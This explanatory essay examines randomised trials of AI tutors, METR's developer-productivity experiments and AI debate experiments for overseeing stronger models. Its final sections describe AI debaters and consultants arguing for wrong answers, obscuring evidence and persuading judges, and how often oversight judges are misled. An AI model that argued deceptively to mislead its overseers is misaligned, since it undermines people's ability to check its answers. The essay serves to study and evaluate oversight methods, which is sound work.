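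A tutor's designers may care more about the pupils who did use it. Suppose that a share *p* of the pupils offered the tutor use it (the take-up), that these pupils gain *u* on average, and that the others gain nothing. The effect of assignment, *a*, averages over both:

$$a = p \times u + (1-p) \times 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u = \frac{a}{p}.$$

If 20 of the 100 pupils offered the tutor use it and gain 0.50 SD each, the average gain over all 100 is 0.10 SD. Dividing by the share who used it, *p* = 0.20, recovers the 0.50. Sometimes a share *q* of the comparison group also uses the tutor. Pupils who would use it with or without the offer raise both groups' averages equally, so the divisor becomes the difference in use, *p* − *q*.

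This calculation never compares users with non-users, but it needs three assumptions. The offer must be assigned at random. It must affect a pupil's score only through that pupil's own use of the tutor, so that a pupil who ignores the tutor scores the same as they would have without the offer (economists call this the exclusion restriction). And the offer must not deter anyone who would otherwise have used the tutor. Randomisation guarantees only the first assumption. Even if all three hold, the result applies only to pupils whose use the offer changed, and more reluctant pupils might gain less.

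Dividing also adds no evidence, because it enlarges the standard error in the same proportion as the effect. A result that could easily be due to chance before the division still could be afterwards. The same arithmetic would apply to a trial of AI assistance for people who review AI systems' work, since some reviewers would never consult the assistant.

### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, offers hints and questions but not answers. Oreopoulos and Low tested it over two years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, where pupils who are behind in mathematics attend daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions practising on Khan Academy, where they could open Khanmigo with one click. The other grades continued with their usual mix of teaching, worksheets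 and, in 14 of the schools, other practice software.

Pupils had to attend these sessions anyway, so the trial didn't depend on volunteers. Those in the chosen grades averaged 30 minutes a week on Khan Academy, roughly what its developer recommends. The outcome was each pupil's score on MAP, a standardised test that the district gives every pupil three times a year.

Assignment to the programme raised scores by about 0.06 SD per school year. The estimate was 0.02 in the first year and 0.08 in the second, when pupils practised more, but these estimates are too imprecise to show that the programme improved. The evidence for any effect is borderline. The two-year estimate has a 95 per cent range from just below zero to 0.13. The main analysis measured gains term by term. Its P value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the programme did nothing) was 0.04 by the standard method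 and 0.05 by a method that is more reliable with only 53 randomised grades.

By Kraft's benchmarks, the effect, if real, is medium-sized and its cost is very low, because the licence costs about $15 per pupil a year and the district was already paying for the sessions. However, Khan Academy uses pupils' MAP scores to choose their exercises, so the practice may suit that test particularly well. Oreopoulos and Low also registered Tennessee's state test as a main outcome, and its results, which are still to come, should help to show whether it does.

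### What the 0.14 measures

The paper also gives an effect of 0.14 SD for a full year of active participation. This figure comes from the division above, here the second-year effect of 0.084 divided by 0.61. Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, writes in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that he wants to "anchor on" it.

But 0.61 is the average share of the year's terms that pupils in the chosen grades spent in the remedial sessions, not the share of pupils who used Khanmigo. Pupils leave the sessions once their scores are good enough. So 0.14 (95 per cent range about 0.01 to 0.27) estimates the effect of a year of everything in these sessions, including the practice. It is too high if pupils keep benefiting after they leave. A district can use it to guess what a pupil who stays all year will gain, but the average pupil in a chosen grade gained less.

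Oreopoulos and Low included pupils who had left the sessions in their analysis, even though this dilutes the effect of assignment. Excluding them would have made a successful programme look worse, because the pupils it helped most would leave first. Among pupils still in the sessions, those in the chosen grades had indeed started the term 0.09 SD behind the others. Excluding the leavers barely changed the estimate this time, but it would have undermined the randomised comparison.

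The researchers also divided the second-year effect by other measures of use:

| Measure of use | Difference between the groups | Implied effect |
|---|---|---|
| Share of terms in the sessions | 0.61 | 0.14 SD for a full year |
| Hours of practice | about 11 | 0.008 SD per hour |
| Skills mastered per week | about 2.9 | 0.029 SD per weekly skill |
| Chats with Khanmigo per week | about 1.7 | 0.048 SD per weekly chat |

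All four rows express the same result. The last row includes everything that the practice achieved as part of the chats' effect, so it is very little help in estimating the effect of a chat. Assignment changed both practice and chatting, and dividing the result cannot separate their effects.

### How much the pupils used the tutor

Message records for 563 pupils in the second year show that they seldom used Khanmigo. Although 96 per cent messaged it at least once, the median pupil did so on only a third of practice days, and in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions where they had made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The most common kind of message, at 39 per cent, was a bare answer to a question from Khanmigo. These answers could reflect minimal effort, or simply the fact that the tutor asks questions. Some pupils made unrelated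 requests, such as for jokes or, in one case, an essay on the history of pizza.

Take-up therefore depends heavily on the definition of use. Dividing 0.084 by 0.96 gives an effect on users of 0.09 SD. A company that treated the 17 per cent as take-up could advertise an effect of 0.49 SD. That figure would be wrong because pupils who ignored Khanmigo after a mistake still did the practice, which may have raised their scores.

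In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor easier to reach by having the chat window open automatically, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils sent messages.

They think practice explains most of the gain, because the gain is similar to what Khan Academy achieves without AI. An earlier quasi-experimental study of the website estimated the gain at 0.0047 SD per hour on average and 0.0086 in the most efficient classrooms. The estimate from the Tennessee trial is 0.0072 SD per hour over both years. The comparison is reasonable but weak, because the trial's 95 per cent range runs from about zero to 0.015 SD per hour. Khanmigo could have added nothing or doubled the gain.

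Within the chosen grades, pupils who mastered more skills made larger gains, while the number of chats made no difference once the researchers had adjusted for skills mastered. This again compares pupils who chose how much to chat. The adjustment would also remove any benefit the chats had by helping pupils master skills, so the result can't show that the chats were useless.

To isolate the tutor's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign some pupils to Khan Academy with Khanmigo and others to Khan Academy alone. A companion experiment in a single class came closer by randomising access to an AI tutor. Pupils did better on the next question with its help, but the estimated effect on a short test a week later was small and imprecise.

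### A study assistant at Maryland

The AI tutor in the University of Maryland trial, where grades fell, was a study assistant that the university had built. The provost, Jennifer King Rice, asked for the trial before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students. Liu and colleagues grouped 30 instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly gave half of them the assistant for the autumn term of 2025. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew its answers from course materials the instructor selected.

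The fall of 0.37 SD in final grades came from comparisons within the same course. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower with the assistant, a difference significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. Recorded participation in online activities fell by 0.90 SD in the same-course comparisons. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college. Sponsorship is unlikely to explain these results, because the university was testing its own product and Rice is one of the paper's co-authors.

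However, only about 15 per cent of students with access ever opened the assistant, and roughly 40 per cent of those had a single session, as Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*. Most of the use was in one or two science and technology courses. If access affects grades only through use, the effect on users is

$$\frac{-0.37}{0.15} \approx -2.5 \text{ SD}.$$

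A loss that large would take the median student below the 1st percentile, in many cases after one session with a chatbot. The same calculation for participation gives −6 SD. The 15 per cent take-up figure is for all the courses with the assistant, and take-up may have been higher in the courses used to estimate the −0.37. But even a take-up of 30 per cent would imply a loss of 1.2 SD per user, which is still far too large to believe. So either the assistant also lowered the grades of students who never opened it, or something else lowered the grades.

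### Could the assistant have harmed students who never used it?

Liu and colleagues argue that their results must be interpreted in light of the wider AI environment at the university and in society. Students had other AI tools. In *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, the blogger L O L G O P (2026) explains that an official assistant on the course page may have made using AI seem expected or permitted. Students might then have used ChatGPT for more of their work and learned less. In that case, the exclusion restriction fails and the figure of −2.5 is meaningless, but the effect of assignment could still be real.

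The explanation is possible, but it requires a very large change in behaviour. In China, Strömberg and colleagues estimated that students who took up AI lost 0.84 SD in mathematics. If Maryland students who turned to other chatbots because of the assistant lost that much, 44 per cent of each class would have had to turn to them to lower the average by 0.37 SD. An icon on a course page seems unlikely to have had that effect on students who already had ChatGPT. Moreover, students who relied on AI in the Turkish and Chinese studies got higher scores on the work they did with it, whereas homework scores at Maryland stayed the same or fell.

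The instructors may instead have changed their teaching. An instructor who expects the assistant to answer questions might set fewer discussions and quizzes, which would reduce recorded participation for the whole class. This would be an effect of access, and it would explain the fall in participation better than students' use of chatbots does. But the fall could also be due to chance, because some instructors already set fewer online activities and more of them may have received the assistant.

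Bartanen argues that with so little use we should expect an effect near zero, and that a reader could reasonably dismiss the findings for that reason alone. That goes slightly too far, because low use rules out only one way that access could affect grades. But low use does make the result surprising enough that we should carefully examine how easily chance could have produced it.

### How much thirty instructors can show

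Instructors usually set and mark their own exams, so a final grade reflects the instructor's standards as well as the student's work. If two instructors teach the same course and only one has the assistant, their students' grades will differ when one marks more strictly, even if the assistant has no effect. Such differences tend to cancel out over many pairs, but Liu and colleagues had only 30 instructors in all.

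Statisticians allow for this by calculating how many independent students the sample is worth. If *n* students are in classes of size *m*, and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in grades that lies between classes, the effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

The trial had 2,379 students, or about 79 per instructor. If ρ is 0.05, the denominator is 1 + 78 × 0.05 = 4.9, and the effective sample size is about 485 students. Larger classes would hardly help, because with 30 instructors and the same ρ, the effective sample size could not exceed 600, however many students each instructor taught.

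For grades that instructors set themselves, 0.05 is probably too low. With 485 effective students, a simple comparison would have a standard error of about 0.09, and a fall of 0.29 SD would be clearly significant. A P value between 0.05 and 0.10 implies a standard error of roughly 0.15 to 0.18. By the same simple formula, that corresponds to only 130 to 180 effective students and a ρ of 0.15 to 0.22. (This is a rough reconstruction, since it ignores the matching of courses and any adjustment for students' backgrounds.)

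Because so few students used the assistant, chance differences between instructors are at least as likely to explain the fall as harm from access. The trial was still useful to the university, because the 95 per cent range for the full sample, by the same rough estimate, runs from about −0.6 to at most 0.06 SD, which leaves little room for a benefit. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Rice said there were no clear findings and that the university would hold off on a wider release, which seems right. The trial provides much less evidence about AI tutoring in general, because only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in the mode that guides students towards an answer instead of supplying one.

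### Comparing classes with their own past

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, which encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own courses and gave them technical help. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start at once or wait a term. They compared the change from each class's earlier results, so an instructor who always marks strictly or leniently would not distort the estimate.

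Scores on exams taken without AI, typically supervised and on paper, rose by 0.32 SD (range 0.06 to 0.59). Students' engagement did not detectably change. Chance would not easily explain the gap between this result and Maryland's.

Li and colleagues attribute the result to instructors designing the tools themselves. They may be right, but the trial doesn't test this because they did not randomly assign some instructors to use a standard tool. Many of the instructors also added practice questions, simulations or role-play, and students might have learned from those without AI. The sample may also be flawed. As planned in advance, the researchers left out classes whose curriculum or assessments had changed meaningfully during the study. If introducing AI made such changes more likely, the remaining classes were no longer a fair comparison. Use was again uneven, and one instructor reported that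 some students used the tool a lot and "the rest used it once".

In the Tennessee trial, randomisation means that the gain can't be explained by keener pupils choosing the programme, though it could still be due to chance. The trial could not isolate Khanmigo's effect, because every pupil who got the tutor also got the practice. In the Maryland trial, randomisation prevented instructors who were enthusiastic about AI from choosing the assistant, but with only 15 instructors in each group, one group might still have marked more leniently than the other. A common examination marked by outsiders would have removed that problem, and a survey of students' use of other chatbots in both groups would have tested the researchers' explanation.

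## Software developers who would not work without AI

Researchers in Tennessee and Maryland struggled to measure the effects of AI tutors because students seldom used them. Researchers who study software developers now have the opposite problem, because a trial needs people who will work without AI, and many developers rely on it so heavily that they won't, even for pay.

METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, found developers who would not work without AI when it repeated one of its own trials. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each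 would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

Tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. Earlier field studies had found gains, but they counted lines of code or numbers of changes, which can rise with AI use even when developers get no more work done. METR avoided this problem by defining the tasks before randomising them.

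The developers were free to ignore the AI, so they must sometimes have chosen to use it when it slowed them down, either because they misjudged it or because it made the work easier. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew best.

The result is less certain than its publicity might suggest. The range corresponds to a P value of about 0.03. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for trials of people using AI, recommends a P value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects. Becker and colleagues also warned that the slowdown might not apply to smaller or less familiar projects, or to later models.

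### What the developers believed

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20 per cent, which was about 40 percentage points off the measured result. Outside experts were no more accurate, with 34 economists predicting a 39 per cent saving and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38 per cent.

The developers were much better at predicting which tasks would take longest. The correlation between predicted and actual times was about 0.6 both with and without AI. Developers learn from experience how long tasks take, but nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so a mistaken belief about the time saved can last through months of use. The students in Turkey similarly misjudged how much they had learned with a chatbot.

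People still report large gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, at 1.4 to 2 times. Seven people gave two or more estimates of at least a tenfold gain in value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

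### The second trial

METR began another trial with newer tools in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
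| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both results from the second trial are consistent with AI making no difference, but the change between the trials is hard to explain by chance. If the first result and the returning developers' result are treated as independent, the ratio of time with AI to time without it fell by about 31 per cent, with a range of roughly 5 to 50 per cent. This estimate is rough because the ten developers who returned may not have been typical of the original sixteen.

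METR calls the new data unreliable and thinks AI's true benefit was probably larger than they show. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Becker and colleagues had listed this as a possible bias in 2025, when it mattered less. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some of the same people.

Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers who did take part said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another said that working without AI was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber.

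### How withheld tasks lower the estimate

Suppose AI halves the time needed for 40 per cent of a developer's tasks and saves 5 per cent on the rest. If all the tasks would take equally long without AI, the true average saving is

$$0.40 \times 50\% + 0.60 \times 5\% = 23\%.$$

Now suppose the developer withholds half of the tasks on which AI saves most. Of every 100 tasks, 20 with the large saving and 60 with the small one reach the trial, and it finds

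$$\frac{20 \times 50\% + 60 \times 5\%}{80} \approx 16\%.$$

Randomisation works perfectly here, and 16 per cent is the correct estimate for the tasks submitted. Recruiting more developers who behaved the same way would only reduce the uncertainty around that estimate. If the developer withheld every task with the large saving, the estimate would fall to 5 per cent.

The example assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up. The first trial gives some reason to doubt this, since its developers expected AI to save them time but it slowed them down. If developers can't tell, withholding tasks might hardly bias the estimate. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) offers some evidence that they can. This reanalysis found a speedup of 6 per cent over all tasks, but 12 per cent on those where the developer had predicted a substantial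 saving. So AI probably would have helped more on the withheld tasks, though the reanalysis can't show how much more. It also estimated a speedup of 25 per cent for the developer who gained most, but the highest of 57 estimates is probably partly due to chance.

Developers also abandoned some tasks after learning that they could not use AI, and one developer finished none of them. This can bias the comparison even among submitted tasks. Suppose half the tasks take one hour without AI, half take three, and AI saves 20 per cent on both. The averages should be 2 hours without AI and 1.6 with it. If developers abandon half of the long tasks when they can't use AI, the average for finished tasks without AI drops to about 1.67 hours, and the apparent saving shrinks to 4 per cent. Adjusting for predicted times, as the first trial did, would remove much of this error.

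Timing tasks had also become harder. Some developers worked on another task while an AI agent ran, or ran several agents at once, and could not easily say how long each task had taken. Some also produced work of different quality with AI, for example by writing more tests. These problems could bias the estimate in either direction. METR judged that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, but that minority probably included the heaviest users of AI.

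### Faster at which tasks?

A time saving of 18 per cent makes someone about 1.2 times as fast, far below the threefold gain in METR's survey. The two figures come from different people and different months, and the survey answers may be exaggerated. The figures may also refer to different work, because people change what they do when AI makes some tasks quicker.

*Task Substitution and Uplift*, a note by METR (2026), gives the example of a programmer who writes four documents and four code changes a day, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change. The same work now takes six hours instead of eight, so the programmer is 1.33 times as fast. But if the programmer still spends four hours on each activity, they now make eight changes. That day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, which gives a gain of 1.5 times. Under simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies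 between these two figures.

The gap widens as AI speeds up some tasks more than others. In the note's second example, AI makes code changes five times as fast. The gain is 1.67 times on the old work, 3 times on the new work and 2.24 times in value. The programmer who reports a threefold gain is right about how long today's work would have taken without AI, but would not have done all of that work without it.

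METR's trials are hard to place on this scale because developers choose tasks knowing they might have to work without AI. An employer deciding what to pay for a coding tool should care most about value, which is also the hardest of the three to measure.

### Trials that need no willing control group

METR has proposed several ways around the problem, including giving every developer the same task so that nobody can hold back the tasks they want AI for. But researchers then choose the task, and that choice determines much of the result. In an earlier experiment that found a 56 per cent speedup, developers wrote a very basic web server. Becker and colleagues considered this task unlike most software work and probably similar to much of the models' training data. A set task also prevents experienced developers from using what they know about their own projects, which seemed to matter in the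 first trial.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) reports a pilot of this design in which nobody had to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, a speedup of 1.8 times. People may accept an older model more readily than none, but the comparison doesn't measure how much either model helps relative to working alone. Researchers could estimate that by running a series of such trials and multiplying the speedups, but the errors would compound, and the first trial would still need some participants to work without AI. Studies of oversight may need the same compromise if reviewers refuse to check code without an assistant.

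Another option is to assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That removes most of the reason to withhold particular tasks, but more people would refuse to take part because they might have to give up AI entirely. The trial would also be less precise, because it would no longer compare developers with themselves. Suppose developers' typical task times differ by about 50 per cent (a standard deviation of 0.5 on a logarithmic scale). With 28 people in each group, these differences alone would put a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −23 to +30 per cent around an estimate of no effect.

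Short, intensive trials with higher pay might persuade people to work without AI for a few days. But they can't show how people's work changes over months, and they get more expensive as AI improves, because researchers must pay for the extra hours of unaided work. At $150 an hour, a task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without would cost $300 with AI and $3,000 without.

Researchers can do without a control group by using observational data from ordinary work, but they must then estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. Epoch AI used AI judges to make this estimate for software engineers. It warns that the result is only an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something else. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as before 2025. Kwa inferred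 that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, but this estimate depends on economic assumptions that some colleagues dispute.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the firms' software output did not rise as much. With AI agents, reviews took longer and more code needed revision. METR's trial would not have counted a reviewer's extra work, because it timed only the developer who did each task. However, the firms chose when to adopt the tools, and other changes at the same time could have affected their output.

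METR also used internal data and interviews to study one company, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises the main estimate, which is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion as they can the two trials, whose data METR has released.

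### Changing models and changing users

Even if a trial has a willing control group, the AI model may change while the trial is running. In an example from the guidelines for AI trials, a company silently updates a model halfway through, so participants in the same condition receive different treatments. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the version, but the result may then describe a model few people still use. METR let developers choose their own tools, which kept the second trial realistic but means that its estimates may average over several models.

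The guidelines also warn of spillover, where one person's use of AI affects the results of people without it. If a developer's colleague uses AI to write good documentation, the developer's next unaided task may go faster, which would make the trial underestimate AI's benefit. Poorly written AI code could have the opposite effect. In METR's design, spillover can even occur within one person's work, because the same developer switches between conditions on the same project. Researchers can reduce spillover by assigning whole teams to each condition, but then they have fewer independent units to compare, as in trials that assign whole schools.

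Users may also get better at working with AI, although Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, or worse at working without it. Suppose a task once took a developer 60 minutes unaided and now takes 60 with AI, but after a year of relying on AI the developer would need 75 minutes alone. A trial run now would correctly find that AI saves 20 per cent of the time, although the developer is no faster than before. This loss of skill would make AI look more useful, which is the opposite of the effect of withheld tasks, which make it look less useful than it is. METR's two trials cannot show whether this happened, because they did not track how each developer's unaided speed changed on comparable tasks.

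## Debate experiments and the choice of baseline

The size of the gain reported in AI debate experiments depends heavily on what researchers choose to compare debate with. They can run the same questions through a model under any condition they like, so they rarely have trouble getting a comparison, whereas METR struggled to find developers who would work without AI.

### One question under each method

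Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s. The correct statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The other was that it paid for exploratory research into such flights and gave up after concluding that they were not viable.

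In a debate, researchers assign one statement to each of two copies of an AI model, and both write an opening argument. For example, one copy points out that the Concorde airliner entered service in 1976 and that American regulators banned civil supersonic flight over US territory in 1973. The other argues that nobody can ban something that does not yet work. Each then reads the other's argument and replies, for three rounds in all. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks one of the two statements.

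In consultancy, the judge talks to a single AI, the consultant, which argues for one statement and answers questions, such as whether a supersonic airliner ever carried paying passengers. If the consultant is defending the false statement, no opponent will bring up Concorde, so the judge must already know about it or ask the right question.

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate in 2018, argued that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If they are right, the honest debater should usually win, even when the judge could not work out the answer alone.

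### Debates about a hidden text

The first experiments, which Kenton, Siegel and colleagues summarise in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, were disappointing. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people argue for opposing answers to hard reading-comprehension questions, but debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve human judges' accuracy.

Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023, when they gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that many errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. But the debaters were skilled people, and debate no longer helped when GPT-4 replaced them.

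In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate between AI models helped judges answer questions about a story. The debaters had read the story and could quote from it, while the judges saw only their arguments and quotations. Model judges chose the right answer 76 per cent of the time, up from 48 per cent without help, and human judges 88 per cent, up from 60. When people questioned a single consultant instead, they scored 76 per cent. Debate therefore improved human accuracy by 28 percentage points over working unaided, but by only 12 over consultancy.

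The 28-point gain includes the benefit of seeing any of the story. People who have read none of it can do little more than guess, so almost any relevant quotation would help them. The 12-point gain over consultancy is better evidence for debate itself, because the consultant could also quote from the story.

The researchers had first tried debate on questions without a hidden text. After a few weeks without success, they switched to the stories and described the failed attempts in an appendix. Their result is therefore evidence that debate works in at least one setting, which they chose partly because it suited the method.

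One reason they preferred stories was that models could argue for a wrong answer about a story without giving up. On mathematics or general-knowledge questions, a debater with the wrong answer would often concede, probably because its developers had trained it to be honest. Concessions make debate look better than it is. If the dishonest debater conceded in a fifth of debates and judges were right in 70 per cent of the rest, their accuracy would be

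$$0.20 \times 100\% + 0.80 \times 70\% = 76\%.$$

Judges would do no better than 70 per cent against a system that never conceded.

### What the consultant may argue

Suppose a judge can't tell good arguments from bad ones and accepts the consultant's answer 80 per cent of the time, whether or not it is right. If the consultant argues for the correct answer on a share *r* of questions, the judge's accuracy is

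$$0.80 \times r + 0.20 \times (1-r).$$

The second term covers the questions on which the consultant is wrong and the judge happens to reject its answer. In most of the early experiments, researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so *r* is 0.5 and the judge's accuracy is 50 per cent. If the consultant instead argues for the answer it thinks correct, and is right 90 per cent of the time, accuracy rises to 74 per cent.

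A debate score of 76 per cent is therefore 26 points higher than the score for the first kind of consultancy and 2 points higher than the score for the second, even though the judge is equally unable to spot a bad argument in both kinds of consultancy.

Someone who simply accepted every answer from the same AI would be right 90 per cent of the time, so by that standard debate loses 14 points. But accuracy treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad. Suppose the AI answers 1,000 questions, 900 of them correctly, and that judges of debates are 76 per cent accurate whether the AI is right or wrong:

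| Method | Wrong answers accepted, out of 100 | Right answers rejected, out of 900 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100 | 0 | 90% |
| Consultant argues its own answer | 80 | 180 | 74% |
| Debate | 24 | 216 | 76% |

Debate blocks 76 wrong answers but also 216 right ones. That is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does at least three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it might if the AI is writing code for a hospital. In practice, debate would probably block fewer than 76 wrong answers, since the questions an AI gets wrong tend to be hard.

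Assigning the consultant a side at random is useful partly because it gives researchers plenty of wrong answers to study. Kenton and colleagues also describe it as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the people giving feedback can't tell right answers from wrong ones. But a person who asks an AI a question today normally gets the answer the AI rates highest. Zhang and colleagues compare someone deciding whether to accept that answer to the judge in consultancy. Open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its own side, is closer to that person's situation.

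### Judges who can answer for themselves

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared debate with several baselines on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, science, logic and stories. Gemini 1.5 Pro made the arguments, and four models of different strength judged them. Debate beat randomly assigned consultancy on every type of task, but the researchers consider this a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. They would have been more impressed if debate had clearly beaten a judge that answered the question directly.

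With a hidden text, three of the four judges did better after a debate than when they answered without the text. All four did better still when the researchers let them read it. Where nothing was hidden, the results were mixed:

| Judge | Accuracy after debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (P = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (P = 0.10) |
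| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Lower |

One P value of 0.037 among four comparisons is weak evidence of a benefit. Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle judges the most informative, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger system to learn from. They also suspect that training prepares models much better for answering questions than for judging debates. If so, a little training in judging might improve the results.

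The researchers then looked at cases where the AI argued for its own preferred answer. In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to be convinced when the AI was wrong as when it was right. In debate, they caught many more of its wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones, as in the table of 1,000 questions. On the hidden-text tasks, open consultancy was more accurate overall. The first version of these results understated the accuracy of open consultancy because of an error in how the researchers had selected the data, which they found and corrected after a reader questioned the figures.

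### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which Ethan Elasky and colleagues posted in May 2026, makes a fairer comparison. One AI solves a problem and argues for its solution. In the debate condition, a second AI, the critic, reads the solution and says whether it agrees. The baseline, open consultancy, is the same procedure without the critic. No AI has to argue for an answer it thinks is wrong, and the judge sees the whole problem.

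The researchers compared the two conditions on the same 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles. They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that accepted all 1,000 answers in the earlier example would have 90 per cent accuracy but a macro-F1 of only about 47, because it would never identify a wrong answer.

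| AI that argues | Judge | Problems | Gain from adding a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

Debate's gain over consultancy for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. Debate scores hardly changed, but the judge did better with consultancy. About half of the original gain therefore came from a prompt that lowered the consultancy baseline.

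The gains appeared only where the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In a sample of correct verdicts by gpt-oss-20B, the judge had done its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of consultancies but in only 16 to 31 per cent of debates. With a critic present, it mostly summarised the arguments. Further rounds of argument after the critic's first message added almost no benefit.

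The researchers suggest testing for both conditions before relying on debate. That is sensible, but finding out whether the critic is better than the judge requires problems with known answers. The explanation is also still a hypothesis, since it rests on only five pairs of models. Two of the three pairs that benefited worked on puzzles and neither of the other two did, so the type of problem may also have mattered.

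### People before and after a debate

Carro and colleagues also ran debates without a hidden text. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and very fast supercomputers, and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides. Five experiments involved 507 people, but the main result comes from 92 who answered a question, read a debate about it and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Nineteen people switched to the right answer and four switched away from it.

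A separate group of 80 people questioned a consultant, which the researchers had assigned to one of the two statements. Sixteen people switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it, so accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Average confidence nevertheless rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a bigger increase than debate produced.

The tests behind these results compare each group with its own earlier answers. The improvement after debate was statistically significant and the change after consultancy was not, but that alone doesn't establish that debate was better. A rough calculation from the published figures gives two ways to compare the groups:

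| | Debate minus consultancy (points) | Approximate 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 9 | −6 to 24 |
| Change in accuracy | 19 | 2 to 36 |

The estimates differ because the debate group started 10 points lower. A group that starts below 50 per cent tends to improve even if people change their answers at random, because more of them start with a wrong answer than a right one. A quarter of the debate group switched answers. Random switching at that rate would have raised the group's accuracy by about 4 points. It rose by 16, so debate probably helped, but these numbers are too small to show by how much.

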